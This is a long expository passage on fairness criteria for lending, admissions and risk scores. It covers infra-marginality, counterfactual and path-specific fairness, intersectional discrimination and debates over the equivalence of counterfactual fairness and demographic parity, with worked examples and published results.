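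Bhadane and colleagues developed a test that allows for such hidden causes. If sex has no direct effect on admission, then under their assumptions the following must hold for every department l:

max P(L = l, D = 1 | B = b) + max P(L = l, D = 0 | B = b) ≤ 1

The first term is the proportion of all men who both applied to department l and were admitted, or the same proportion for women, whichever is larger. The second term is the equivalent for rejections. A sum above 1 would show that hidden causes alone could not have produced the data.

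In the Berkeley data, the sum is largest for department C, where 11% of all the women applied and got in and 21% applied and did not. The total, 32%, is far below the limit. The researchers also drew a million sets of probabilities consistent with the data, and none violated the condition. They conclude that the fairness of the admissions is "undecidable" from these figures.

However, the test could not have detected even the most severe discrimination in these six departments. If every department had admitted all of its male applicants and rejected all of its female ones, the largest sum would still have been 44%. A violation is possible only if the share of men and the share of women applying to the same department add up to more than 100%. The result therefore reflects how widely applicants were spread across departments, not how the committees treated them.

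### One cutoff, unequal rates

Even with no hidden differences and no disputed factors, a lender that applies the same standard to everyone can approve groups at different rates. Here are two invented groups of 100 applicants:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with an 80% chance of repaying | 50 | 20 |
| Applicants with a 60% chance | 0 | 60 |
| Applicants with a 40% chance | 50 | 20 |
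| Average chance of repaying | 60% | 60% |
| Approved with a cutoff of 70% | 50% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 67% | 27% |
| False positive rate | 25% | 10% |

The groups have the same average chance of repaying and face the same cutoff, but group 1 has more people above it. The problem of infra-marginality is that approval and error rates depend on everyone above or below the cutoff, while a double standard would show up among the people close to it, the marginal cases.

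To approve 35% of each group, the lender would have to refuse 15 people in group 1 with an 80% chance of repaying and approve 15 in group 2 with a 60% chance. It would still make 70 loans, but the expected number repaid would fall from 56 to 53.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues measured this effect with data on 3,377 Black and white defendants from Broward County, Florida. They estimated each defendant's risk of committing a violent crime and set a single cutoff that would detain the riskiest 30%. It would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

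They then required parity while still detaining 30% of defendants. The table compares each result with the single cutoff:

| Requirement | Detainees whom the single cutoff would release | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Conditional parity, given prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

Conditional parity required the smallest trade-off, but it still required one. Prior convictions do not capture everything that predicts risk, so defendants in the same bin still had different risks. The best rule that satisfied conditional parity therefore used different cutoffs for Black and white defendants with similar records. Treating more factors as legitimate would reduce the trade-off but also weaken the protection.

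The researchers recommend looking at the cutoffs, which are visible in an algorithm but hard to infer from human decisions. This can also expose gerrymandering, since a lender that favors Black men and white women over other applicants with the same scores must be using different cutoffs for different cells. But a single cutoff doesn't ensure fairness if the scores are unfair. A lender that gives every Black woman the same score, as in the earlier example, can refuse all of them without changing the cutoff.

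### When differences in merit are themselves unjust

Foulds and colleagues object to using infra-marginality to defend unequal rates. They argue that this defense assumes society is a level playing field, so that differences in measured merit or risk are legitimate. Intersectionality theory holds that racism, sexism and poverty help produce those differences, often with greater effect on people who face several of them at once.

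Foulds and colleagues' main example is a university that predicts applicants' grades. Students from marginalized groups may have had worse health care, more chronic stress and more discrimination, all of which can lower their grades. An accurate prediction would reflect these effects. They therefore separate the statistical task of predicting grades from the policy question of whom to admit, and argue that accuracy need not be the university's main goal. If potential is roughly equal across groups, they think parity between groups and between cells is usually desirable. Their criteria for an intersectional definition of fairness include correcting differences caused by structural oppression instead of building them into the system.

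This reply is an objection to inferring that a result is fair because the lender used one standard. The arithmetic still holds, since groups with different risk distributions will usually have different rates under a single cutoff, whatever caused the difference. Corbett-Davies and colleagues make the narrower claim that a single cutoff satisfies one important idea of equality, and they measure only immediate costs and benefits. Their estimates of violent crime also depend on arrests, which may be biased.

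Parity can be a poor remedy even when the disadvantage is unjust. If low wages make some borrowers more likely to default, approving more of them does not raise their wages, and a default can leave them worse off. A university place, by contrast, may help a student make up for earlier disadvantages. As another option for the courts, Corbett-Davies and colleagues mention offering released defendants social services that reduce the risk of reoffending.

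Foulds and colleagues accept some unequal rates when they result from legitimate differences between groups, such as the choice of department in university admissions. But if societal biases steered women away from the departments with the most places, as Bickel and colleagues believed, that choice is also a product of unfair conditions, and by Foulds and colleagues' own criterion a university should correct for it.

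## Counterfactual fairness and how it is tested

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) requires that the prediction for a person be the same as it would have been had that person's protected attribute been different. This criterion compares a person with a hypothetical version of the same person, whereas parity, calibration and conditional parity compare different people.

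An auditor needs a causal model to work out what else would have been different if a person's protected attribute had been different. This is a set of equations that specify which variables influence which, including unobserved background factors.

### One applicant in three steps

Suppose a lender approves everyone with a credit score above 630 and does not look at race. According to the auditor's causal model, credit scores follow the equation

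X = 600 + 50U − 40A

Here A is 1 for Black applicants and 0 for white applicants. U stands for background factors unrelated to race, such as how carefully a person handles money. The 40 points are the effect of race on the score, for example through discrimination in hiring and housing.

A Black applicant has a score of 610, so the lender refuses him. The auditor tests that decision as follows:

1. Infer the background factors from the record. Since 610 = 600 + 50U − 40, U must be 1.
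2. Change the attribute by setting A to 0, and keep U at 1.
3. Recompute the score and the decision. The score is now 650, so the lender would approve him.

The lender's rule is therefore not counterfactually fair. In general, let D(a′) be the decision a person would get if race were a′ and everything that race influences changed with it. The definition requires

P(D(a) = 1 | X = x, A = a) = P(D(a′) = 1 | X = x, A = a)

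for every record x, actual race a and alternative race a′. The probabilities allow for whatever the record leaves uncertain about U.

The lender could satisfy this by adding 40 points to every Black applicant's score, so that decisions depend only on U. It would then have to use race to be fair. Kusner and colleagues make the same point with car insurance. In their example, members of one race prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than others, and aggressive drivers of any race also prefer red cars. An insurer that predicts accidents from color alone overcharges members of that race. In a linear model with both color and race, the race term exactly cancels the overcharge.

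Any prediction based only on information that the protected attribute does not influence is counterfactually fair, but few recorded facts about a person meet that condition. Kusner and colleagues tried to predict first-year grades for 21,790 American law students, and believed that race and sex influenced every other variable in the data. They therefore used only how far each student's college grades and admission test score were above or below what race and sex alone would predict. The typical prediction error was 0.918, compared with 0.873 for a model that used all the variables and 0.894 for one that left out race and sex. Some of the added error may not matter, because the researchers consider the first-year grades biased.

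### Changing only the attribute

A simpler test changes only the race column in the data or, as in the hiring audits of language models, only the name in a prompt. The lender above would pass because its rule does not use race. It refuses a man with a score of 610 whichever race the column contains.

Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, measured how much this difference matters. They simulated a bank that bases its decisions on salary and account balance, and the simulation lowers both for women. In one illustration, a woman earning $35,000 would, as a man, have earned $50,796 and had a larger balance.

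Situation testing, the older method, compares the refusal rate of the 15 women most similar to each woman with that of the 15 most similar men. It identified 55 possible cases of discrimination among 1,712 women. Alvarez and Ruggieri instead picked the 15 men most similar to the woman's male counterpart in the causal model, and found 288 possible cases, including all 55. They also tested counterfactual fairness by rerunning the bank's rule on each woman's counterpart, and found 376 women whom the bank refused but would have approved as men.

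The choice of method matters less when the attribute has little influence on the rest of the record. In the law school data, the older method found 33 cases by race and the new one found 256, while by sex they found 77 and 78.

The comparison groups also let Alvarez and Ruggieri put a confidence interval around each claim, which a court may want. The interval shows whether similar people have the same experience, but it does not account for errors in the causal model, which the method takes as given.

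### Individual effects and average effects

An auditor testing for counterfactual fairness would detect the rule that approves only Black men and white women, even by changing one attribute at a time. The lender would refuse an approved Black man if he were white, and changing any other applicant's race would also reverse the decision.

It also catches the lender that approves people with an even number of d characteristics, because changing any single attribute reverses every decision.

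The average effect of race is zero even for the lender that favors Black men and white women. If everyone were Black, the lender would approve all the men and none of the women, or 50% of applicants. If everyone were white, it would approve all the women and none of the men, which is also 50%. The average effect of sex is zero too. Kusner and colleagues reject average effects as a fairness criterion because strong discrimination against half the population can cancel strong discrimination in favor of the other half.

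Kusner and colleagues' definition averages over anything the record leaves out. Suppose loan officers see applicants in person, but the auditor's data do not include sex. Given only that an applicant is Black, the chance of approval is 50%, and it would also be 50% if the applicant were white. These decisions pass the test, although changing race would reverse every one of them. They would fail a stricter version that Kusner and colleagues mention, which requires the two decisions to match with certainty. Kusner and colleagues prefer the original, partly because the two versions are equivalent when the prediction depends only on the record and background factors. An auditor who uses the original definition should at least include every protected attribute in the record.

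### Changing several attributes at once

Suppose four lenders all refuse the same Black woman. The table shows what each would have decided had her race, her sex or both been different, with the same background factors:

| The lender approves | As a white woman | As a Black man | As a white man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone except Black women | Approved | Approved | Approved |
| Only white applicants | Approved | Refused | Approved |
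| Only white men | Refused | Refused | Approved |
| Only Black men and white women | Approved | Approved | Refused |

An auditor who changed a Black woman's race or sex, but never both together, would find no unfairness to her at the lender that approves only white men, because that lender also rejects white women and Black men. Changing both together isn't enough on its own either, because it would compare her only with a white man, whom the lender that approves Black men and white women also rejects.

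Testing single changes is enough if the auditor tests people in every cell. Let h(race, sex) be the chance of approval for someone with a given set of background factors. If race makes no difference to Black women with those factors, then

h(Black, woman) = h(white, woman)

If sex makes no difference to white women with the same factors, then

h(white, woman) = h(white, man)

Together these imply that changing both attributes makes no difference to the Black woman. The second equation comes from testing white women, so the argument fails if the data contain none with her background factors. In that case, the auditor can use the causal model to change both attributes directly. Kusner and colleagues' definition allows this because A can stand for several attributes.

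If an auditor allows a small difference for each attribute, the differences can add up. Suppose changing a person's race may alter their chance of approval by at most 5 percentage points, and the same limit applies to sex. Changing both can then alter it by up to 10 points, and changing ten attributes with the same limit can alter it by up to 50.

Full counterfactual fairness can also imply demographic parity in every cell. If decisions depend only on background factors, and these have the same distribution among Black women, white men and every other group, the approval rates must be equal. This follows only when the auditor can calculate the background factors exactly from the record, as in the credit score example. In that case, unequal rates after the correction would show that the causal model is wrong.

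### Allowing some causal routes

Full counterfactual fairness removes every effect of the protected attribute on the decision, including effects that many people consider legitimate. Path-specific versions remove only the effects that occur through certain causal paths.

Suppose a woman applied to medicine at the biased university described earlier but, under the causal model, would have applied to computer science if she were a man. If her chances match the acceptance rates, changing her sex would raise them from 15%, the rate for women in medicine, to 45%, the rate for men in computer science. If the auditor treats the choice of program as legitimate and holds it fixed at medicine, her chances rise only to 25%, the rate for men in medicine. The university then has to remove a 10-point effect instead of a 30-point one.

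In this version, Kusner and colleagues hold the allowed variables at their actual values and change the attribute everywhere else. They would accept the choice of department as a legitimate route if the applicant controlled that choice.

A path-specific test resembles conditional parity, but it holds a woman's preparation fixed instead of comparing her with whichever men applied to the same department. The engineering department in the earlier example passed conditional parity while discriminating against well-prepared women. A path-specific test would detect that discrimination if the causal model includes preparation.

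Several teams developed this idea at about the same time. In 2017, Kilbertus and colleagues introduced the term "resolving variable" for a variable that is influenced by a protected attribute but is still a legitimate basis for decisions. In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) credit Nabi and Shpitser with a method for measuring the effect along particular routes, and Chiappa with using such effects to measure discrimination.

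### Interactions inside the causal model

A causal model can itself hide unfairness to an intersectional group. Suppose the four race-by-sex cells are equal in size, and discrimination lowers the average credit score to 560 for Black women, while everyone else averages 600. An analyst who assumes that race and sex have separate effects that add up will estimate these averages:

| | Actual average | Additive estimate | Difference |
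|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 560 | 570 | −10 |
| Black men | 600 | 590 | +10 |
| White women | 600 | 590 | +10 |
| White men | 600 | 610 | −10 |

If the lender treats these differences as background factors and bases its decisions on them, it will favor Black men and white women. The attempt to remove the effects of race and sex would therefore produce a mild form of fairness gerrymandering. Kusner and colleagues' equations for the law students have this additive form.

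Yang, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2020), in *Causal intersectionality for fair ranking*, avoid the problem by adding an interaction term. With G for sex and R for race, each coded 0 or 1, the equation for a score becomes

Y = b₀ + b₁X + b₂G + b₃R + b₄GR + error

The coefficient b₄ measures any effect specific to one combination of race and sex. The method then recomputes each person's score as if everyone belonged to the most disadvantaged group, such as Black women, and ranks people by the results. A variable can count as resolving for one attribute but not for another. For example, a university could accept choice of department as an explanation for differences by sex but not by race.

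The main simulation models a moving company that hires people by a qualification score. Sex affects the score by 0.12 directly and by 0.8 through weight-lifting ability, while race affects it by 0.08 directly. If weight-lifting ability is treated as a resolving variable, the correction removes only about 13% of the effect of sex.

White men were 40% of the applicants but 62 to 64% of those at the top of the original ranking. After the correction, white men's share of the top places was just above their share of the applicants, while Black men's share of the top places was 1.5 times their share of the applicants. Under the stated equations, a perfect correction would have selected white and Black men at equal rates, so estimation error, chance or some unstated detail of the simulation must explain the difference. The stated equations contain no interaction, so this simulation does not test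 the method's main advantage.

Real data on medical care provide a better case for treating cells separately. Yang and colleagues ranked 15,675 people by how much care they used, to choose whom to help first. White women were the most likely to reach the top of the list and Black women the least likely. The four groups reached the top at more similar rates in the corrected ranking, which used a separate age curve for each cell.

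The results for COMPAS risk scores were more extreme. Yang and colleagues ranked 4,162 defendants from lowest to highest risk, as if deciding whom to release first. Black men were 59% of the defendants but 46 to 49% of those near the top. When the correction did not treat prior arrests as resolving, the first 500 places all went to Black defendants. A likely reason is that COMPAS scores take only ten values. The correction shifts every score in a cell by the same amount, so it can move a whole block of defendants past another. When the researchers selected 1,000 or 1,500 people, each group's share of those selected was close to its share of the population.

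### Counting multiple and intersectional discrimination

Alvarez and Ruggieri used the law school data to compare multiple discrimination with intersectional discrimination. They count multiple discrimination when a person is worse off both because of race and because of sex, with each tested separately. They count intersectional discrimination when a person is worse off because of the combination of race and sex, treated as a single attribute. They say EU law recognizes only multiple discrimination.

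They invented a highly selective admission rule based on college grades and test scores, which accepted 505 of 21,790 applicants. These are the numbers of cases among the roughly 1,800 women who were not white:

| Test | Multiple discrimination | Intersectional discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | 5 | 113 |
| Their own test, with 15 people in each comparison group | 8 | 130 |

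They conclude that a law limited to multiple discrimination would miss most intersectional cases. The numbers support this if the law requires proof on both grounds, but they don't show that an audit of race alone would miss these cases. For people flagged only by the intersectional test, similar applicants were refused 93% of the time, while white applicants similar to their white counterparts were refused 23% of the time. The corresponding rates for sex were 96% and 94%. Most of the difference between 8 and 130 therefore seems to come from requiring an effect of sex that hardly exists in these data.

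The two tests also compare the applicant with different hypothetical people. The test for multiple discrimination compares her outcome with what it would have been if she had been white, and then with what it would have been if she had been a man. The intersectional test compares it with what would have happened if she had been anything other than a non-white woman, which groups white women, white men and non-white men together. Alvarez and Ruggieri accept that the counts can therefore be expected to differ, though they had not expected the intersectional count to be higher.

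Kanubala and Valera object that this work does not isolate effects beyond the sum of the separate effects of race and sex. They define discrimination as intersectional only if race and sex each have no marginal effect but their interaction has one. The rule that favors Black men and white women fits this definition, but their simulated example of intersectional discrimination does not. It disadvantages only Black women, which also lowers the averages for women and for Black people. If the four groups are equal in size, each average falls by half the penalty.

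### When the data fit more than one answer

Even a correct diagram of which variables influence which may not determine what would have happened to a particular person. Suppose half of Black applicants and half of white applicants have good credit records, and a lender approves exactly those people. At least two accounts fit these data perfectly. In the first, nobody's record depends on race. In the second, half of all people would have a good record only if they were Black, and the other half only if they were white. A Black applicant with a bad record would still be refused if he were white under the first account, but would be approved under the second.

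An experiment that assigned race at random could not settle the question, because half of each group would have good records either way. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that the equations in a causal model are generally impossible to refute, even with experimental data on every variable, and they recommend treating such models as provisional.

Rho and colleagues calculate a range of answers. Their method starts with causal diagrams that fit the data and the analyst's background knowledge. It then samples many possible sets of hidden factors and equations, and reports the middle 95% of the results as the range. In a simulation with 50,000 records, the ranges contained the true values.

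They applied it to COMPAS, counting scores above 5 out of 10 as high. For sex and age, the table shows how the chance of a high score would have changed for people with particular records:

| Defendants | Hypothetical change | Change in chance of a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Women, misdemeanor, at most 2 prior charges | Had they been men | +8 to +47 points |
| Women, felony, at most 2 prior charges | Had they been men | −6 to +31 points |
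| Women, misdemeanor, more than 2 prior charges | Had they been men | −36 to +7 points |
| Women, felony, more than 2 prior charges | Had they been men | −41 to −2 points |
| Under 30, misdemeanor, more than 2 prior charges | Had they been over 30 | +3 to +37 points |
| Under 30, felony, more than 2 prior charges | Had they been over 30 | +1 to +25 points |

The ranges are too wide to measure any of these effects precisely. Some women seem likely to have received higher scores if they had been men, and others lower scores, which an average would hide. At least part of this pattern comes from how the researchers coded prior charges, which they recorded only as "at most 2" or "more than 2". In their diagram, sex affects the score only through a person's criminal record. A woman in the lower category can therefore only stay there or move up, and one in the higher category can only stay there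 or move down.

Rho and colleagues report no counterfactual effect of race, so COMPAS satisfies counterfactual fairness for race. This result follows from their causal diagram, which has no path from race to prior charges or to the score. They built the diagram partly with an algorithm that looks for statistical independence and partly from their own assumptions. Under this diagram, the racial gap of about 25 points comes from hidden common causes, such as where people live, and they estimate this part at 23 to 28 points. They still consider the gap unfair, because an algorithm may infer a defendant's neighborhood and use it against Black people.

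Yang and colleagues drew a causal diagram with arrows from race to both prior arrests and the COMPAS score, and their correction moved Black defendants far up the ranking. Whether COMPAS is counterfactually fair by race therefore depends on which team's diagram is right.

### Hidden common causes

A hidden common cause can also change whether a decision about one person counts as fair. The auditor in the first example may have estimated the 40-point effect of race by comparing average credit scores. Suppose 25 of those points come from regional differences in wages, and Black applicants are more likely to live in low-wage regions for reasons the auditor does not count as effects of race. The applicant with a score of 610 would then have had 625 as a white man, still below the cutoff of 630, so the refusal that looked unfair would be counterfactually fair.

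Alvarez and Ruggieri call the assumption that no such causes exist "particularly deceitful" because it is hard to test and to correct. Kilbertus and colleagues examined how sensitive counterfactual fairness is to this confounding in a 2019 paper. The disagreement is sometimes partly moral. Kusner and colleagues argue that if race is protected, anything that causes a person's race, such as the mother's race, should usually be protected too.

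In *Implementing Causal Perception*, Álvarez (2026) compared two causal models of German credit data that differed by a single arrow. In one model, sex could affect credit risk directly, while in the other it could do so only through a person's finances and the loan requested. He used each model to decide on the same 300 applicants, approving those with at least a 70% predicted chance of being a good risk.

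| | With the arrow | Without the arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Women approved | 24.0% | 43.8% |
| Men approved | 83.3% | 60.8% |
| Accuracy of ranking (0.5 is chance) | 0.563 | 0.555 |
| Approval rate if everyone were a woman, minus the rate if everyone were a man | −15.0 points | +3.7 points |

The models disagreed about 65 applicants, or 22%. Both were only slightly better than chance at ranking applicants by risk, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer either. Yet being a woman lowers the chance of approval on average according to one model and slightly raises it according to the other.

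Each model made its own lending decisions, so the different approval rates describe two lending rules and do not show whether the models would give different results for the same rule. The last row is an average, so opposite effects on different people could cancel out. The cutoff also equals the overall share of good risks, so many predictions may lie close to it, where small differences between the models change decisions.

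Kusner and colleagues suggest requiring approximate counterfactual fairness under several competing models at once. For the applicant with a score of 610, the lender would have to give similar decisions at 610, 625 and 650. A hard cutoff at 630 cannot meet this requirement, but a chance of approval that rises gradually with the score could. Álvarez objects to merging competing models into one result because he thinks their disagreement is worth measuring.

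## Objections to counterfactual fairness

Every causal test so far assumes that the question "what would the lender have decided if the applicant had been white?" has an answer, even when the data cannot determine it. Some critics doubt that it has one. Others accept the question but argue that counterfactual fairness amounts to demographic parity, or that enforcing it would lead to worse decisions by almost anyone's standards.

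### What it means to change someone's race

A causal model treats race as one variable, and neighborhood, schooling and credit history as separate variables that race influences. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do with Machine Learning?*, object that many of these supposed effects are part of what race or sex is. Being unmarried, for example, is part of being a bachelor, not an effect of it, so it makes no sense to ask how a bachelor's taxes would change if he stopped being a bachelor but stayed unmarried. Similarly, if being Black in the United States partly consists of facing segregated housing and closer policing, "the same applicant, but white, with the same address and police record" may not describe a possible person.

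*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) raises a related objection. According to the summary in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022), counterfactual fairness may require an incoherent theory of social categories, because some categories may not allow the hypothetical changes it relies on.

The objection applies most directly to path-specific tests, which hold facts such as an applicant's neighborhood fixed while changing race. Full counterfactual fairness lets the neighborhood change too, but it still holds background factors fixed. The auditor therefore has to find something about the person that is neither an effect of race nor part of what race is.

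Counterfactuals are harder to define for combined attributes. An auditor who changes a Black woman's race and leaves her sex alone assumes that being a woman is the same thing for Black and white women. In a causal model, changing a Black woman into a white man gives the same result whether race or sex is changed first. If changing race also changes what being a woman involves, the order may affect which hypothetical person results. The interaction term that Yang and colleagues use lets the effect of sex differ by race, but it still treats race and sex as attributes that can be changed separately. An auditor could avoid this by treating the four combinations of race and sex as values of one attribute, but would still have to explain what changing a Black woman into a white man involves.

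### Perceived race and narrower claims

One reply is to change only what the decision-maker perceives. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) accept that an analyst must say exactly what "changing an individual's race" means. They suggest that changing the name on a job application, or hiding a person's appearance, can sometimes avoid the difficulty. An experimenter can make these changes for combinations of attributes too. With four lists of names, one for each combination of race and gender, an experimenter would detect an employer who favors Black men and white women.

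The test covers only the moment of decision, so it misses any effect that race had on an applicant's record beforehand. The blog post *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) reports that critics fault some audits for this kind of gap between the hypothetical change and how people expect race to affect someone's life. Its example is Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 experiment with names on fake résumés.

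Another reply is to make narrower claims. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024), who co-wrote the original paper on counterfactual fairness, accepts that race has many components and that no single intervention obviously controls them all. But he denies that this means no aspect of race can be a cause. For example, an auditor could meaningfully ask whether a lender would have approved a Black woman if appraisers had valued her house as they value similar houses in white neighborhoods.

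Silva's reply is effective against the claim that race cannot cause anything, but less effective against Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection. Separate answers about appraisals, schools and policing do not together answer the question about "the same person, but white". Someone also has to decide which components to include. The result is a version of path-specific fairness, and its meaning depends on how clearly the causal paths are defined.

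Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, point out that changing a person's race while keeping their zip code can produce a combination that is rare in the population. They instead compare each person with a real member of the other group who has the same recorded outcome and the most similar finances. They do not claim that this is a valid causal counterfactual. In effect, it is conditional parity applied to pairs of people, and it has the weaknesses of matching. Their method also assumes a protected attribute with two values, so it does not determine whether a Black woman should be matched with a white woman, a Black man or a white man.

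Álvarez keeps the causal models but gives up the idea that one of them is the true model of a social system. He treats each as a worldview, so a decision is biased only relative to a particular person's model. This avoids the claim that race has one correct set of effects. But if a refused applicant wants to know whether the lender wronged her, the answer depends on whose model is used.

### The argument that it is only demographic parity

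Rosenblatt and Witter argue that counterfactual fairness is "basically" equivalent to demographic parity. They prove one theorem for each direction.

The first theorem starts from a counterfactually fair rule and assumes that the background factors are independent of the protected attribute. With D(a) for the decision a person would get if race were a, the proof is a chain of equalities:

P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D(a) = 1 | A = a)
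= P(D(a′) = 1 | A = a)
= P(D(a′) = 1 | A = a′)
= P(D = 1 | A = a′)

The first and last steps hold because setting people's race to what it already is changes nothing. The second step is counterfactual fairness, averaged over everyone in group a. The third uses independence, which means both groups have the same mix of background factors, so giving everyone race a′ leads to the same approval rate in each.

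Bhadane and colleagues proved the same result in 2025 for a model of Berkeley admissions that has no hidden common causes. Under that model, the overall gap in admission rates is evidence of a violation even if every department treated men and women alike. Kusner and colleagues had noted the connection in an appendix.

The second theorem concerns the converse. Rosenblatt and Witter argue that any rule that satisfies demographic parity becomes counterfactually fair after a "trivial" modification. Suppose a lender approves half of its Black applicants and half of its white applicants. Let U be a background factor that equals 1 for everyone the lender approves and 0 for everyone else. U is independent of race because the approval rates are equal. The rule can then be restated as "approve if U = 1" without changing any decision. In this model, changing a person's race has no effect on U, so the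 lender counts as counterfactually fair.

Silva objects that this U is only a mathematical construct. It is just a new name for the decision, whereas a background factor in a causal model is supposed to exist before the decision and help produce it.

### Where the two criteria agree and where they part

In the earlier credit example, race lowers every Black applicant's score by 40 points. Suppose white applicants average 600 and Black applicants 560, and a lender approves everyone above the average for their own race. The lender approves half of each group, so the rule satisfies demographic parity. The rule is also counterfactually fair, because changing an applicant's race would shift their score and their cutoff by the same 40 points, leaving the decision unchanged.

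Silva's counterexample drops the assumption that race has the same effect on everyone. Each person has two potential scores, one as a white person and one as a Black person, and the scores follow bell curves. Let the standard deviation be 50 in both cases. The lender's rule and the observable data stay the same, and demographic parity holds whatever the correlation between the two scores. The table shows what happens to a Black applicant with a score of 610, whom the lender approves:

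| Correlation between a person's two potential scores | Chance of approval had he been white |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 72% |
| 0 | 50% |

The lender is counterfactually fair only in the first row. No experiment can show which row is right, because nobody ever has both scores.

A counterfactually fair predictor can also leave a racial gap when background factors are not independent of race. In the earlier variation on the credit example, regional wages account for 25 points of the 40-point gap. A lender that adds only the other 15 to every Black applicant's score is counterfactually fair, but Black applicants still average 25 points less and will get fewer loans under a single cutoff. Rho and colleagues similarly find a racial gap for COMPAS without a counterfactual effect of race.

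Rosenblatt and Witter defend independence partly on moral grounds. They take background factors to represent what a person can control, and think it would be wrong for a person's "worthiness" in that sense to depend on race. But independence is also a factual claim, and selection can make it false. Silva discusses an example by Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in which a disability halves the time a person can study. Someone with the disability who still earns grades good enough for law school is probably exceptional, so among applicants the disability is associated with unusual ability. Fawkes and colleagues fear that a counterfactually fair predictor would treat this person as an average applicant without the disability. Silva answers that if the disability never raises anyone's grades, a suitable predictor ranks a disabled applicant at least as high as a nondisabled one with the same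 grades.

### Who chooses the causal model

The most important premise of Rosenblatt and Witter's theorem is that the analyst may choose the causal model after seeing the rule. They acknowledge that Nilforoshan and colleagues had shown that demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness once someone has specified the causal model, and they present their theorem as covering the case where nobody has. The two sides therefore disagree less about the mathematics than about whether a causal model built to fit the rule can show that the rule is counterfactually fair.

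One theorem implies that any lender that satisfies demographic parity can invent a causal model under which it is also counterfactually fair. Inventing such a model should not count as showing fairness, because a causal model is a claim about how the world works and can be wrong. An auditor should therefore ask for evidence about the model before accepting the result.

Rosenblatt and Witter's own experiment also suggests that the choice of model matters. They predicted law students' grades and compared the results for four cells defined by race and gender:

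| Method | Typical error | Detectable difference between cells |
|---|---|---|
| All variables, no fairness requirement | 0.881 | Yes |
| Kusner and colleagues' method based on how far students exceed or miss expected results | 0.908 | Yes |
| Rescaling predictions within each cell | 0.919 | No |
| Kusner and colleagues' method based on an inferred background factor | 0.936 | No |

Rescaling was more accurate than the method that infers a background factor, and it also satisfied parity. The inferred-factor method failed parity, although it is supposed to be counterfactually fair. Silva attributes such failures to wrong causal models rather than to the definition of counterfactual fairness. One possible error is modeling the effects of race and sex as additive, which can leave gaps between groups defined by both race and sex.

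Rosenblatt and Witter found that rescaling and the inferred-factor method ranked the same 40 Black men very differently. This surprised them because, by their theorem, both methods are counterfactually fair. Each method is probably fair only under its own causal model. Two rules can therefore produce the same distribution of predictions for every group but give the better predictions to different individuals.

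Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, combine the two criteria in a practical method. They run a model twice for each person, once with each value of the protected attribute, and average the two predictions:

new score = ½ × [f(x, 0) + f(x, 1)]

One paper calls a model counterfactually fair if f(x, 0) = f(x, 1), a definition that drops the causal model and changes only one column of the data. It proves that averaging the two scores gives perfect demographic parity "under mild assumptions". The averaged score depends only on x, the rest of the record, so parity is guaranteed if x has the same distribution in both groups, which is usually not true of real data. On three standard datasets, the method reduced the parity gap by at most 38%.

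### If parity held only for marginal groups

Accepting the equivalence between demographic parity and counterfactual fairness one attribute at a time would allow fairness gerrymandering again. In a population where the four race-sex groups are equal in size, the lender that approves only Black men and white women approves half of each race, so Rosenblatt and Witter's construction applies. If U is 1 for Black men and white women and 0 for everyone else, then U is independent of race, and a model in which U alone determines approval makes the lender "counterfactually fair" by race. The same construction works for sex. Yet the model implies that a Black man would still have been approved had he been white, although the lender refuses every white man.

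The construction fails if the protected attribute is the combination of race and sex, because the attribute then determines U, so U cannot be independent of it. Rosenblatt and Witter used all four cells in their law school test, which avoids the problem.

### The dominance theorem

Nilforoshan and colleagues' objection concerns consequences. They imagine a college that sees each applicant's race and test score and has a limited number of places. Every decision-maker values an applicant according to

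chance of graduating if admitted + λ × (1 if the applicant belongs to the target group, otherwise 0)

The target group might be one underrepresented in higher education. Decision-makers set λ, the weight on diversity, to 0 if they care only about graduation and higher if they also want diversity. With λ = 0.25, a decision-maker would accept a graduation chance 25 percentage points lower to admit someone from the target group.

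The theorem covers any set of decision-makers who agree on which applicants are worth admitting if there is room and on how to rank applicants within each group, though they may disagree about how much weight to give group membership. A policy is strongly dominated if there is another policy within the limit on places that they all prefer.

Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that, for almost every possible distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies one of several causal criteria is strongly dominated. These criteria include counterfactual fairness, path-specific fairness and counterfactual equalized odds. The last requires equal admission rates across groups, both among people who would graduate if admitted and among people who would not.

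The reason is clearest for counterfactual equalized odds. If everyone agrees on the ranking within each group, a policy that cannot be improved must admit everyone above some cutoff in each group. With two groups, the college can choose only one cutoff, because the number of places then determines the other. Requiring equal admission rates among future graduates fixes that choice. Admission rates among everyone else could then be equal only by coincidence. A small change in the applicants would make them unequal, since both rates depend on everyone above the cutoffs (infra-marginality). With four race-by-sex groups, the college has three free choices but six equations to satisfy.

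### The admissions simulation

The simulation has 100,000 applicants, a third of them in the target group, and the college admits half. Applicants in the target group have had fewer educational opportunities on average, which lowers their preparation and test scores. Nilforoshan and colleagues set λ to 0.25 and calculated the best policy under each of five causal criteria. In every case, another policy would have produced more graduates and a more diverse class.

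The best counterfactually fair policy was a lottery that gave every applicant a 50% chance of admission. It would admit about 16,700 people from the target group. By the simulation's published equations, roughly 31,000 of the 50,000 admitted students would graduate. If the college instead took the top-scoring half of each group, the class would be equally diverse and roughly 38,000 would graduate. The college could then replace a few of the weakest students from the majority with the next-best applicants from the target group, and the class would still have more graduates than under the lottery while also being more diverse.

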